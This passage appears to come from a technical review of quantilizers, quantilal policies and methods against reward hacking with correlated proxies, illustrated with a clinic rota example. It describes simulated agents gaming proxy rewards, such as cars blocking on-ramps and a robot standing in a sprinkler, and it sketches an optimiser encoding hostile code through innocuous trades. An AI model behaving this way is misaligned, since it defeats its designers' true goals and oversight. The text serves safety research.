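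Choosing q well also requires an accurate estimate of ε. A clinic that believes the average hidden cost is 0.5 will set q to 0.32. If the true average is 2, its worst-case utility is about 2.1, which is less than the 3 it would get by imitating the managers.

### Butterfly effects

Ordinary actions may have very large costs that nobody notices. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Taylor remarks that making a single burrito could plausibly change the course of history for the worse. It could equally change it for the better, so the two possibilities roughly cancel out when people make burritos in the usual way. They need not cancel out for a quantilizer, because choosing from only half of the base distribution could exclude every burrito with good long-term effects and keep every one with bad effects.

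The same could happen with rotas. Suppose that, through some long chain of events, half of the managers' rotas do 1,000 points of good and the other half do 1,000 points of harm, so their average effect is zero. If we count only the harm, the average hidden cost is 500 and the guarantee is worthless. If we also count the good, the hidden reward can be positive or negative, and Carey's results leave imitation as the safest choice.

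In practice, a program that ranks rotas by the number of patients seen would draw ones with good and bad long-term effects about equally often, because its ranking is unrelated to those effects. This is a sensible reply for a simple program, but it assumes that the ranking and remote consequences are unrelated, and the worst-case guarantee was supposed to work without such an assumption. The assumption is less safe for an agent that can predict those consequences and takes them into account. Taylor suggested looking for limits on how far a bounded computation can exploit butterfly effects, but did not derive any. A commenter proposed comparing the agent's predictions of the future with and without a given burrito. If the predictions differ greatly for many different burritos, the agent can trace butterfly effects, and if they do so for only a few, the agent should avoid those few.

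### Loss and regret

Another commenter on the same post thought the quantilizer idea was excellent but objected that it bounds the wrong quantity. Even if the hidden cost is limited, a quantilizer might get far less utility than someone acting at random, and nothing limits its regret relative to the best available action.

The complaint about utility is correct if the clinic knows only that the quantilizer's hidden cost is at most 1/q times the managers', because it can't bound the quantilizer's hidden cost without knowing something about the managers'. But if the clinic knows that the average error is at most 0.5, it can compare the managers' rotas with the quantilizer's. The managers' rotas are worth at most 5.5 on average, and the best quantilizer's are worth at least 6.84.

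The complaint about regret is harder to answer. Suppose the managers would write a certain brilliant rota once in a million weeks. It could be worth 500,000 points more than its score without raising the average error above 0.5. A quantilizer would almost certainly miss it, but so would any other agent that relied on the scores.

A bound on regret therefore has to leave out competitors that rely on actions very rare under the base distribution. Huang and colleagues measure how well the base covers a competitor by C, the ratio of the competitor's probability to the base probability, averaged over the competitor's own choices. They prove that for any method and any C of at least 16 that the base allows, there is a problem in which the method falls short of some competitor with that C by at least ¼√C·σ, where σ is the root-mean-square error of the scores. A competitor that draws evenly from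 the best 1% of responses has C = 100, so with σ = 0.05 the shortfall can be at least 0.125. Their algorithm matches this limit up to a constant factor if its caution setting suits C and σ.

Everitt and colleagues obtain a bound on regret from different assumptions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can stay in any state, and high rewards are common, in that for any δ at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a reward of δ or more. If a fraction m of the states are corrupt, an agent that picks uniformly at random from the states above the threshold δ lands in a corrupt one with probability at most m/(1 − δ). Its average true reward is then at least δ(1 − m/(1 − δ)). With the best choice of δ, its regret is at most 1 − (1 − √m)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this bound is about 0.06. The bound is strong because the assumptions exclude cases where high-reward actions are rare.

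### Quantilizers and optimisers with limited output

A more sceptical argument is that a quantilizer is merely an optimiser with a narrow output channel. Suppose someone draws a long public list of strategies at random from the base distribution. About one in every 1/q of them belongs to the best fraction q, so an optimiser can usually find one early in the list and identify it by its number, using roughly log₂(1/q) bits. With q = 1/1,000, an optimiser limited to about 10 bits of output can do as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, if the base distribution consists of random programs, a short program has a fairly high probability, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q might choose the best strategy that fits into 10 bits. Anyone who thinks that restricting a powerful optimiser's output is not enough to make it safe should have the same doubts about a quantilizer.

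The argument is sound for a base distribution of random programs or random movements. Such a distribution is also a poor choice because nearly all random commands to a coffee-making robot would just make it twitch. The robot would make coffee only if q were very small, and the bound on the hidden cost would then be useless.

With a base distribution of human actions, the same 10 bits instead select one of about a thousand things that a person might have done, and the optimiser can't use them to write a program or message of its own. If people with a joystick get the robot to make coffee half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 needs only two bits to do better than they do on average. The comparison with a limited optimiser therefore does not refute the guarantee, but it shows that a small number of bits is no protection in itself. It also leaves open what happens when the agent makes many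 choices, because a few bits per decision can add up to a long message. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends the hidden-cost problem to such sequences.

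## Repeated and sequential decisions

A clinic uses the same classifier to read scans all day, and a program that writes one rota also writes the next. The same hidden weaknesses then affect many decisions, and the best policy for a single decision may not be the best for a series of them.

### Many scans and one classifier

Suppose ten patients have appointments on Monday: four adults without implants, three adults with implants and three children. The clinic relies on the second hospital's audit, and the radiologist charges 5 per scan. If the clinic treats each appointment as a separate problem, it knows what kind of scan to expect each time. It uses the classifier for adults, whose scans can cost at most 1.43 without implants or 4 with them, and sends every child to the radiologist, because a child's scan could cost 20. The fees come to 15 and the adversary can add 12 through the adults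 with implants, for a total of 27.

Planning the whole day at once gives a better guarantee. If the clinic also uses the classifier for each child with probability 0.2, the expected fees fall to 12. The adversary can still add only 12, either through the adults with implants (3 × 4) or through the children (3 × 0.2 × 20), so the total is 24. Planning each appointment separately in effect gives the adversary a new budget for every patient, even though all ten scans go through the same classifier, with the same weaknesses.

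Taylor derived the general rule. Let α(x) be the expected number of times that case x will appear, and β(x) the probability of using the system when it does. The expected total cost is

Σ α(x)[β(x)c(x) + (1 − β(x))k].

Each unit of training budget placed on case x adds α(x)β(x)/p_train(x) to this total. The worst-case use cost is therefore at most dε exactly when α(x)β(x) ≤ d·p_train(x) for every x. As with a single case, the clinic should make each use probability as large as this limit permits:

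β(x) = min{1, d·p_train(x)/α(x)}.

It then chooses d to minimise k·Σ max(0, α(x) − d·p_train(x)) + dε. On Monday the best d is 12.

If every patient comes from the same mix, α(x) is n·p_test(x) and the formula gives the same policy as for a single case, with d multiplied by n. A longer series is therefore not by itself a reason for more caution. The two rules differ when the forecast changes from one patient to the next, as it does with an appointment book.

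Only expected counts matter, so it makes no difference whether cases arrive independently or in clusters. If there is a 1% chance that a school will send 300 children on Monday, the expected number of children rises by 3, and the clinic should cut its use of the classifier for children from 0.2 to 0.1, even if the school party never comes. Keeping track of which scans have already arrived doesn't help, because a fixed β(x) can match the expected number of times any such policy uses the classifier for each kind of scan.

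This argument assumes that the clinic doesn't learn what its earlier decisions cost. If the true diagnoses came back during the day, the clinic could stop using the classifier for children after the first bad mistake. The rule also assumes that the clinic's decisions don't affect who comes next.

### Costs that depend on several decisions

The formula for the total treats the cost of each scan as separate from the others. Suppose a doctor compares two scans of the same patient and catches any mistake that appears in only one. A mistake in one scan then costs nothing, so an audit of single scans would find an average cost of zero, but the same mistake in both scans might cost 100.

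If costs were not additive, the clinic would have to treat a whole day as one case and obtain an audit of whole days. If patients arrive independently, the density ratio of a day is the product of the ratios of its scans. Two children, each with a ratio of 6, give 36, and ten give about 60 million. Even ten adults with implants, each with a ratio of 1.2, give 6.2.

Quantilizers have the same difficulty. Taylor gives an example in which an agent plays two identical games. In each game, it picks a number between 0 and 1 and gains that much utility. The base distribution is uniform. The agent could quantilize each game separately with q = 12.5%, drawing both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1. Or it could quantilize the pair, drawing from the best 12.5% of pairs, those that total at least 1.5.

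Suppose all the hidden cost is on pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair 1/64 of the time. The agent that quantilizes each game separately always produces one, so its expected cost is 64 times the base distribution's. The agent that quantilizes the pair produces one 1/8 of the time, so its expected cost is 8 times the base distribution's, which is the highest multiple any cost function can give for this agent. The table adds a third agent, which quantilizes each game separately with q = 25%.

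| What the agent quantilizes | Average utility | Largest cost multiple | Largest multiple if costs add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each game, q = 12.5% | 1.875 | 64 | 8 |
| The pair, q = 12.5% | 1.67 | 8 | 4 |
| Each game, q = 25% | 1.75 | 16 | 4 |

If we know that costs add, the third agent is better than quantilizing the pair, because it earns more with the same limit of 4. If costs may depend on the pair, only the second agent keeps the multiple to 8.

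The choice gets harder as the series gets longer. Suppose a year has 52 weekly rotas, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 10. Quantilizing each week at 12.5% gives an average score of about 9.4, but the cost multiple could reach 8⁵², or about 10⁴⁷. Quantilizing the whole year at 12.5% keeps the multiple at 8, but the average score is only about 5.7, compared with 5 for imitating the managers. This is because yearly totals vary little relative to their size, so even the best eighth are close to average.

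#### Harm that lies only in the pattern

Taylor also gives an example in which assuming additive costs would be disastrous. A trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share of Google, and the base distribution makes each choice half the time. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. If the file is the source code of a hostile AI, the computer will start that AI.

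No single trade is harmful or even unusual. Each has probability one half under the base distribution, so a program that deliberately spells out the code makes no trade more than twice as likely. If costs were additive, its expected cost would be at most twice the base distribution's. Every trading strategy stays within this factor of two, so the limit rules out nothing. But the program makes one particular sequence of trades 2^1,000,000 times as likely.

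Taylor notes that quantilizing each trade independently would not produce the hostile code, and asks for an assumption about costs that allows independent quantilizing but forbids the code. One candidate is that the total cost is a sum of terms, each of which depends on at most m decisions. If the base distribution makes its choices independently, independent quantilizing then multiplies the expected cost by at most 1/qᵐ. For rotas, m = 2 would cover a nurse who works two heavy weeks in a row, and with q = 0.5 the limit would be 4. But this limit doesn't rule out the hostile code unless q is above 0.5, because the code makes particular runs of m trades 2ᵐ times as likely. The designer also has to know how many decisions can combine to do harm, which in the trading example is a million.

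Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has proposed quantilizing over short periods. An AI helps a person with a long task, and at the end of each period the person reports how likely the task now is to succeed. The AI considers plans the person might have followed anyway and picks one at random from those that should lead to the best reports. However, it could get a good report by misleading the person. If the person working alone would have at most a 0.1% chance of being misled per period, drawing from the best fifth of plans raises this to at most 0.5%. Over twenty periods the risk could still add up to almost 10%, so the method needs a very low risk per period or quick progress.

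### Decisions that change what comes next

The many-case rule does not apply when a choice affects later options. For these problems, Kosoy extended quantilizing to finite Markov decision processes (MDPs), which have finite sets of states and actions. At each step, the agent is in some state s, receives a reward R(s) and picks an action a. It then moves to state t with probability T(t|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action.

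Rewards further in the future count for less, by a discount factor λ between 0 and 1 for each step. The occupancy measure of a policy π is the discounted share of time it spends in each state:

Z_π(s) = (1 − λ)·Σ λⁿ·Pr(the state at step n is s), summed over n = 0, 1, 2, …

We write E_π for an average over this measure, so E_π[R] is the policy's average reward.

The designer also has a reference policy σ, such as the managers' usual behaviour, which takes the place of the base distribution. The adversary attaches a penalty P(s) ≥ 0 to each state, with an average of at most 1 under the reference policy. A number η converts penalties into units of reward, so it is the budget for the average hidden cost. The agent's problem is

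max over π of min over P of E_π[R(s) − ηP(s)], where P(s) ≥ 0 and E_σ[P(s)] ≤ 1.

For a given policy, the adversary should put the whole penalty on the state that the policy visits most often relative to the reference policy. The agent therefore maximises

E_π[R] − η·exp D∞(Z_π‖Z_σ),

where D∞, the Rényi divergence of infinite order, is the logarithm of the largest ratio Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s). The exponential undoes the logarithm, so the worst-case hidden cost is η times the largest ratio. If the policy ever visits a state that the reference policy never visits, the ratio is infinite. Kosoy calls a policy that solves this problem quantilal.

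#### An example with three kinds of week

Suppose the clinic can run a normal week (scoring 5), a busy week (8) or an overtime week (10). After an overtime week the staff must have a normal one. Over the years, the managers have run 50% normal weeks, 40% busy weeks and 10% overtime weeks, with an average hidden cost of at most 0.5. We take λ so close to 1 that the occupancy measure is the long-run share of each kind of week.

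| Plan | Normal, busy, overtime | Average score | Largest ratio | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the managers | 50%, 40%, 10% | 6.7 | 1 | 6.2 |
| Always busy | 0%, 100%, 0% | 8 | 2.5 | 6.75 |
| Alternate overtime and normal | 50%, 0%, 50% | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Quantilal policy | 17%, 67%, 17% | 7.83 | 1.67 | 7 |

Except after an overtime week, the quantilal policy chooses overtime with probability 0.2 and a busy week with probability 0.8. No policy guarantees more than 7, because the adversary can give busy and overtime weeks a hidden cost of 1 each, which averages 0.5 under the managers' policy. A busy week is then worth 7. An overtime week is worth 9, but the normal week that follows it is worth 5, so the pair also averages 7.

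If the staff did not need to rest, the clinic could use an ordinary quantilizer on the three kinds of week. It would draw from the best half of the managers' weeks, which are 20% overtime and 80% busy, and guarantee 7.4. Those shares are impossible because the staff do need to rest. In general, an agent in an MDP can't choose its shares of time freely, because it has to pass through some states to reach others. So a quantilal policy has no simple description as sampling from a top fraction.

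#### What Kosoy proved

There is always a quantilal policy that is Markov, meaning that its choices depend only on the current state and the time. Given any policy that also uses the past, we can replace its choice in each state at each time with its average choice there. The new policy visits every state as often as the old one, so it has the same guarantee. With the discounting described above, there is also a quantilal policy that is stationary, meaning that its choices depend only on the current state. The same is true of ordinary optimal policies.

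But they don't need to randomise, whereas a stationary quantilal policy may have to. In the example, the best stationary policy without randomisation is to be busy every week, which guarantees 6.75. The clinic could also reach 7 with a fixed cycle of one overtime week, one normal week and four busy ones, but it would have to keep track of the week. This cycle is safe only because the penalty depends on the kind of week. If hidden costs could depend on the date, an adversary could target the overtime weeks.

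A quantilal policy can also depend on the starting state, while an ordinary MDP has a policy that is optimal from every starting state. The starting state affects how often the agent visits each state, and therefore where the adversary should put the penalty.

The proof that we can compute the guarantee efficiently relies on the minimax theorem. Randomising step by step is equivalent to drawing a complete deterministic plan at the start. The expected payoff is linear in the probabilities of these plans and linear in the penalties, so we can let the adversary choose first without changing the value. Once the penalties are fixed, the agent has an ordinary MDP with reward R − ηP. Its value is the smallest average of V over the starting states that satisfies

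V(s) ≥ (1 − λ)(R(s) − ηP(s)) + λ·Σ T(t|s,a)V(t) for every s and a.

These inequalities are linear in V and P together, so we can find the adversary's best penalties by solving a single linear program, which takes time polynomial in the size of the problem.

Kosoy first used this to find policies that come as close as we like to the best guarantee. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, then gave a linear program for an exact one. Its variables are the shares of time φ(s,a) that the agent spends in state s taking action a, and the guarantee v. The program maximises v subject to

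v ≤ E_φ[R] − η·(Σ φ(s,a) over all a)/Z_σ(s)

for every state s that the reference policy visits. Other constraints keep the agent out of all other states and make the shares consistent with the transition probabilities. Each inequality for v corresponds to an adversary who puts the whole penalty on one state. To recover the policy, the agent takes each action in proportion to its share of the time in that state.

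### One budget for all the states

*Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar adversary, who can change the reward for any state and action as long as the combined size of the changes stays within a limit. If a norm measures that size, the worst-case loss is the limit times the dual norm of the occupancy measure. When the limit is on the sum of their sizes, the dual norm is the largest share of time spent on any one state and action. If the changes in each state are weighted by the reference policy's share of time there, the dual norm becomes Kosoy's largest ratio.

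Robust planning methods usually let the adversary choose the worst reward in each state separately. Gadot and colleagues prove that the standard state-by-state recursion is too cautious when states share a budget, because it solves the problem for a larger set of rewards with no link between states. In the rota example, spending the whole budget in every state would give normal, busy and overtime weeks hidden costs of 1, 1.25 and 5. The managers' average would then be 1.5, three times the true limit, and the best plan would be to stay busy every week, with a guarantee of 6.75 instead of 7. The clinic made the same mistake on Monday when it treated each appointment as a separate problem.

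The recursion also cannot find the best policy for a shared budget, because any change to the policy also changes the adversary's penalty. Gadot and colleagues instead improve the policy in small steps, and prove that this converges to the best guarantee. Their method needs a smooth penalty, so it doesn't cover Kosoy's largest ratio. However, it can learn from samples when the MDP is too large for a linear program.

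In a small test problem, they drew 1,000 reward functions whose errors were correlated across states. Over the worst 5% of these, a policy trained with a shared budget did better than one trained with a separate budget for each state, and was less sensitive to the size of the budget. They also trained agents on a car-driving task and a simulated four-legged robot, each with a penalised region, and then changed the region's extent. When the change was large, their agents did better than agents trained with a standard reinforcement learning method and agents trained on many varied rewards. None of these tests used the worst possible reward, so the results support the method's practical value more than its guarantee.

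### Unknown environments

Kosoy's result assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities and how often the reference policy visits each state. Errors in rarely visited states matter most. If the managers had really run overtime in only 2% of weeks, the quantilal policy, which runs it in 17%, would do so more than eight times as often as they did. Its guarantee would then be about 3.7, and the clinic would have done better to imitate the managers.

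The result also assumes that costs add up across states, each with its own penalty. If two overtime weeks within a month exhaust the nurses, the state has to include the past month. A state that included the entire history could represent any pattern of harm, but the reference policy would rarely produce any particular history, so the ratios would be enormous.

When Kosoy published the result, the planned next step was reinforcement learning in an MDP that the agent does not know in advance. The main obstacle is traps, which are mistakes the agent can't recover from. An agent that learns by trial and error may fall into a trap before it can recognise it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) lets the agent occasionally hand a decision to an advisor, and proves a regret bound without assuming that the environment has no traps or that it restarts. This approach depends on safe advice.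 *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* requires the advisor to avoid catastrophic actions and to have some chance of taking a nearly optimal one. Kosoy hoped to drop this requirement by using the advisor as the reference policy. The regret bound would then be relative to a quantilal value instead of the optimum, and would include a term for how often the advisor falls into traps.

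*Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that, in general, any algorithm that can ask a mentor for help either keeps asking for ever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It also gives an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero if the mentor's policy comes from a sufficiently simple class. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this second result to any MDP, under standard online learning assumptions, for an agent that can transfer knowledge between similar states.

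*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies a learner facing an adversary, Nature. Each of the learner's hypotheses assigns a convex set of probability distributions to every decision, and at each step Nature can choose any distribution from that set, based on the whole history. The learner therefore doesn't need a hypothesis that predicts the environment exactly. The bounds are on regret, though, and limiting a penalty that the learner never observes would still need a separate argument.

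## Proxy rewards checked only on a reference policy

Kosoy's agent knows the reward for every state and guards against a separate hidden penalty, but in most uses of reinforcement learning the reward is in doubt. For example, nobody can write down everything a good driver should care about, so designers train a self-driving car on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true reward. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward and a low true reward.

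Designers usually trust a proxy because it agrees with the true reward on behaviour they have already seen from a reference policy, such as human drivers or an earlier version of the system. The reference policy's occupancy measure is therefore the training distribution, and the new agent's is the test distribution. Because the agent chooses its actions, the test distribution shifts towards states and actions where the proxy is high.

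### Low average error and high regret

As with the 36-hour rota, a rare error can cause a large loss while barely raising the average error under the reference policy. Suppose a program scores each week's plan at the clinic from 0 to 10, and the score is right except for one kind of plan, which scores 10 but is worth 0. If the managers use such a plan once in 1,000 weeks, the average error is only 0.01. A program that maximises the score uses one every week and gets a true value of 0, so if the best other kind of plan is worth 9, its regret is 9 a week. If the data used to learn the score included no such plan, the error on that data would be zero.

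If the reference policy spends at least a share δ of its time on each state–action pair, and the proxy's average absolute error under that policy is ε, then no policy has an average error above ε/δ. The regret of an agent that maximises the proxy is also at most ε/δ. In the example this limit is 0.01/0.001 = 10. The same error of 0.01 would be harmless if every kind of week made up a tenth of the managers' weeks. How low the training error must be therefore depends on how rare the rarest state–action pair is, and in a large environment δ is practically zero.

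### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a good proxy as one that has a positive correlation r with the true reward, and call it r-correlated. They measure this correlation over the state–action pairs that the reference policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. The proxy can therefore be wrong by any amount on pairs that the reference policy never visits.

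Reward hacking can then be defined as optimising a policy for such a proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy earns. This excludes an agent that does badly because it was trained on the exact opposite of the true reward, since that reward was never a plausible proxy. It also excludes an agent that earns more true reward than the reference policy, even if it falls well short of the best possible.

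The clinic's three kinds of week illustrate this if staff no longer have to rest after overtime. The managers run 50% normal weeks, 40% busy weeks and 10% overtime weeks, with scores of 5, 8 and 10. Suppose the true values are 5, 8 and 4, because overtime exhausts the nurses. The correlation between score and true value is still about 0.44, since overtime is rare and the score is right about the other weeks. The managers' weeks have an average true value of 6.1. A program that maximises the score runs overtime every week, for an average true value of 4.

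Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in five environments. In a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward penalises commuting time and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated when people drive. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. The other environments involve pandemic lockdown rules, where the proxy omits political cost; insulin doses for a diabetic patient, where the proxy favours cheap treatment; a tomato-watering robot, where the proxy rewards standing in a sprinkler because all the tomatoes look watered from there; and a language model. In all five, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimising the proxy without restraint led to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieved.

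### A penalty on where the agent goes

Let m be the new policy's average standardised proxy reward, and let χ² be the χ² divergence of its occupancy measure from the reference policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true reward improves on the reference policy's by at least

(1/r)·(m − √(1 − r²)·√χ²),

measured in standard deviations of the true reward. For the proof, subtract r times the standardised true reward from the standardised proxy. Under the reference policy, the remainder has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz argument that we used for root-mean-square budgets then limits its average under the new policy to √(1 − r²)·√χ², and rearranging gives the bound.

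The agent should therefore maximise its average proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). λ is 0.8 standard deviations for a proxy with a correlation of 0.6, and zero for a perfect proxy. If the bound is positive for the trained policy, the true reward has improved, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a policy exists.

Developers of language models already use the KL penalty on action probabilities in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a model learns to write responses that score well with a reward model trained on people's preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend two changes to this penalty.

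One option is to penalise differences from the reference policy in occupancy measures instead of action probabilities. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly smaller doses looks almost identical to the reference policy at each step but gradually moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee anything about the true reward. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent because its answer does not affect which prompt comes next.

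The second change replaces the KL divergence with χ². If the new policy visits some pair 1,000 times as often as the reference policy, each visit adds about 7 to the KL divergence and about 1,000 to χ².

The method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), estimates the density ratios by training a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's state–action pairs from the reference policy's. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. For the language model, the "true" reward is the score from a larger and more reliable reward model.

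| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.6 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

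The new penalty prevented reward hacking in all five environments and worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions. Most of the benefit came from comparing occupancy measures. Changing from KL to χ² made less difference, and in the pandemic environment a KL penalty on the states visited did better than the new penalty. It scored −10.24, still far below the −2.65 that an agent could reach with the true reward. These results use the best strength for each kind of penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by looking at the true reward, and a designer who has only the proxy can't choose it that way.

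### The worst reward that fits the correlation

ORPO's bound is valid but not the best possible. Liu, Sun and Zheng, in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, let an adversary choose the true reward from every function R that has, under the reference policy,

- a fixed mean M;
- a fixed standard deviation V;
- a correlation of r with the proxy.

The agent looks for the policy whose average reward is highest against this adversary.

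The constraints are averages under the reference policy, but the objective is an average under the new policy π. The density ratio w converts between them, as in the clinic example: E_π[R] = E_ref[w·R], where w(s,a) is the share of time the new policy spends on a state–action pair divided by the share the reference policy spends on it.

We can now write any allowed reward as

R = M + V·(r·R_proxy + √(1 − r²)·U),

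where R_proxy is the standardised proxy and U is a part that the proxy doesn't reveal. Under the reference policy, U has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the proxy. The adversary controls only U. It does best by making U low wherever w is higher than the proxy can account for, which gives the worst-case reward

R* = M + V·[r·R_proxy − √(1 − r²)·(w − 1 − m·R_proxy)/√(χ² − m²)],

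where m is again E_π[R_proxy]. (If χ² equals m², the last term disappears from the worst case.) Liu and colleagues reach the same function with Lagrange multipliers. The set of allowed rewards is not convex, because the standard deviation is fixed exactly, but they show that their solution is still the global minimum. Averaging R* under the new policy shows that the true reward improves by at least

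r·E_π[R_proxy] − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − E_π[R_proxy]²)

standard deviations. Suppose that r is 0.6 and the new policy's average standardised proxy reward is 2. With χ² = 5, the guaranteed improvement is 1.2 − 0.8 × √1 = 0.4. With χ² = 9, the expression is 1.2 − 0.8 × √5 = −0.59, so the new policy might be worse than the old one. ORPO's bound gives 0.35 and −0.67 for the same two policies.

The same policies are always certain to improve under either bound. For positive m, both bounds are positive exactly when m² > (1 − r²)χ², which here means χ² < 6.25. The bounds guarantee different amounts of improvement, so they rank the safe policies differently.

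We can check the clinic example by hand because only two sets of true values have a mean of 6.1, the right standard deviation and a correlation of 0.44 with the scores. One is our original set, (5, 8, 4). The other is about (5.9, 5.2, 10.7), under which overtime is excellent and busy weeks are poor. The last column gives the lower of the two averages, which equals the value from the formula.

| Plan | Average score | χ² | Lowest true average |
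|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the managers | 6.7 | 0 | 6.1 |
| Always busy | 8 | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| Always overtime | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 71% busy, 29% overtime | 8.6 | 1.11 | 6.8 |

Neither busy weeks nor overtime weeks are safe alone, but this mixture of them is guaranteed to beat the managers. It avoids the penalty entirely because its density ratios, 0, 1.76 and 2.94, lie on a straight line when plotted against the scores 5, 8 and 10. The term χ² − m² measures how far the ratios depart from such a line. An agent can therefore favour high-scoring options with no risk beyond the proxy's imperfect correlation, as long as its density ratios rise linearly with the scores. Concentrating on one option moves the ratios off the line, which the adversary can also exploit.

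### States the reference policy never visits

State–action pairs that the reference policy never visits don't affect the mean, the standard deviation or the correlation, so the adversary can make their rewards arbitrarily low. For any policy that visits one of these pairs, χ² is infinite and the worst case is unbounded.

Rare pairs are nearly as much of a problem. If the reference policy spends a millionth of its time on some pair, the reward there can be about 1,000 standard deviations below the mean, even with the standard deviation fixed. A new policy that spends 1% of its time on this pair could lose 10 standard deviations.

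An exact agent would avoid unvisited pairs, but a trained one has to recognise them from samples. Liu and colleagues treated a pair as unvisited when the discriminator's output became infinite. They left such pairs out of the worst-case return and reported separately how much time each policy spent on them. In the tomato world, where they could count visits directly, ORPO spent 0.025% of its time on unvisited pairs and the max-min policy 0.001%. If the worst possible reward on those pairs were −10,000 standard deviations, these visits would lower ORPO's worst-case return by 2.5 and the max-min policy's by 0.1.

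### Experiments with max-min policies

Liu and colleagues used the same five environments. They compared their method with ORPO and with a version of ORPO that had a more thoroughly trained discriminator. All the policies learned from the proxy alone, and the first table gives their true reward.

| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO, better discriminator | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
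| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 |

The max-min policy earned less true reward than ORPO in the traffic, tomato world and language model environments, but more in the other two. It beat the reference policy in all five, while ORPO did worse than the reference policy in the pandemic environment. For the language model, Liu and colleagues also tried averaging five reward models, which raised the true reward only to 16.12.

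The second table gives the worst-case return on visited pairs, in standard deviations above or below the reference policy.

| Environment | ORPO | ORPO, better discriminator | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −5.3 million | −4.5 million | −63 |
| Insulin | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | −1.5 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| Language model | −1.84 | – | −0.10 |

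The max-min policy does much better than ORPO in most environments, but all its worst-case returns are negative. The reference policy's worst-case return is 0, because every allowed reward has the same mean under it, so a designer who cared only about the worst case would keep the reference policy. An exact solution to the max-min problem could never score below 0, so the training did not find one. The very large losses in the pandemic environment imply an estimated χ² in the tens of trillions. A few huge density ratios must account for nearly all of it, and the rewards that would produce such losses are hardly plausible.

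#### Rewards built from known features

A designer may know which features the true reward depends on but not how much each one matters. Liu and colleagues' second method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with no negative weights, so the adversary chooses only the weights. Against such rewards, policies trained this way had worst-case returns of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. The guarantee depends on how complete the list of features is. When the adversary could also use features of the true reward that were missing from the proxy, the worst-case returns fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

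The worst weights can also help a designer find what is wrong with a proxy. Against ORPO's pandemic policy, the adversary put a weight of 0.95 on political cost, the feature the proxy omits.

Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 random sets of weights at each of several correlations and calculated each policy's average return. The max-min policy had the highest average and lowest variance over a wide range of correlations in both environments, and the reference policy had the lowest average. So a designer who thinks these random weights are realistic has good reason to use the trained policy, even though its worst case is poor.

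#### Sensitivity to the correlation

The method needs a value for r, and a wrong value can undo its benefits. Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies for each r from 0.1 to 0.9. In traffic, the policies earned more true reward than the reference policy only when r was 0.3 or 0.4. They did so from 0.2 to 0.6 in the tomato world, and from 0.7 to 0.9 in the pandemic and insulin environments. Outside these ranges, the policies hacked their rewards by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

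Liu and colleagues attribute the failures at low r to excessive caution, but that can't be the whole explanation, because copying the reference policy is the most cautious choice and would have done better. They suggest starting with a moderate value, around 0.3 to 0.4, when nothing is known about r. In the pandemic and insulin environments, this would have produced a policy worse than the reference.

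They chose their values of r by comparing worst-case returns, which doesn't require the true reward, and all of these values fell within the successful ranges. But changing r also changes the set of rewards the adversary may use, so the returns for different values of r are measured against different adversaries.

A designer who can obtain the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour can estimate r directly. Suppose 100 independent pairs of proxy and true rewards give a correlation of 0.6, with a standard 95% confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.71. For a policy with a positive average proxy reward, the guarantee rises with r, so the safe choice is the lower end of the interval. Using 0.46 instead of 0.6 reduces the guaranteed improvement in the earlier example with χ² = 5 from 0.4 to about 0.03.

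#### Errors in the occupancy estimates

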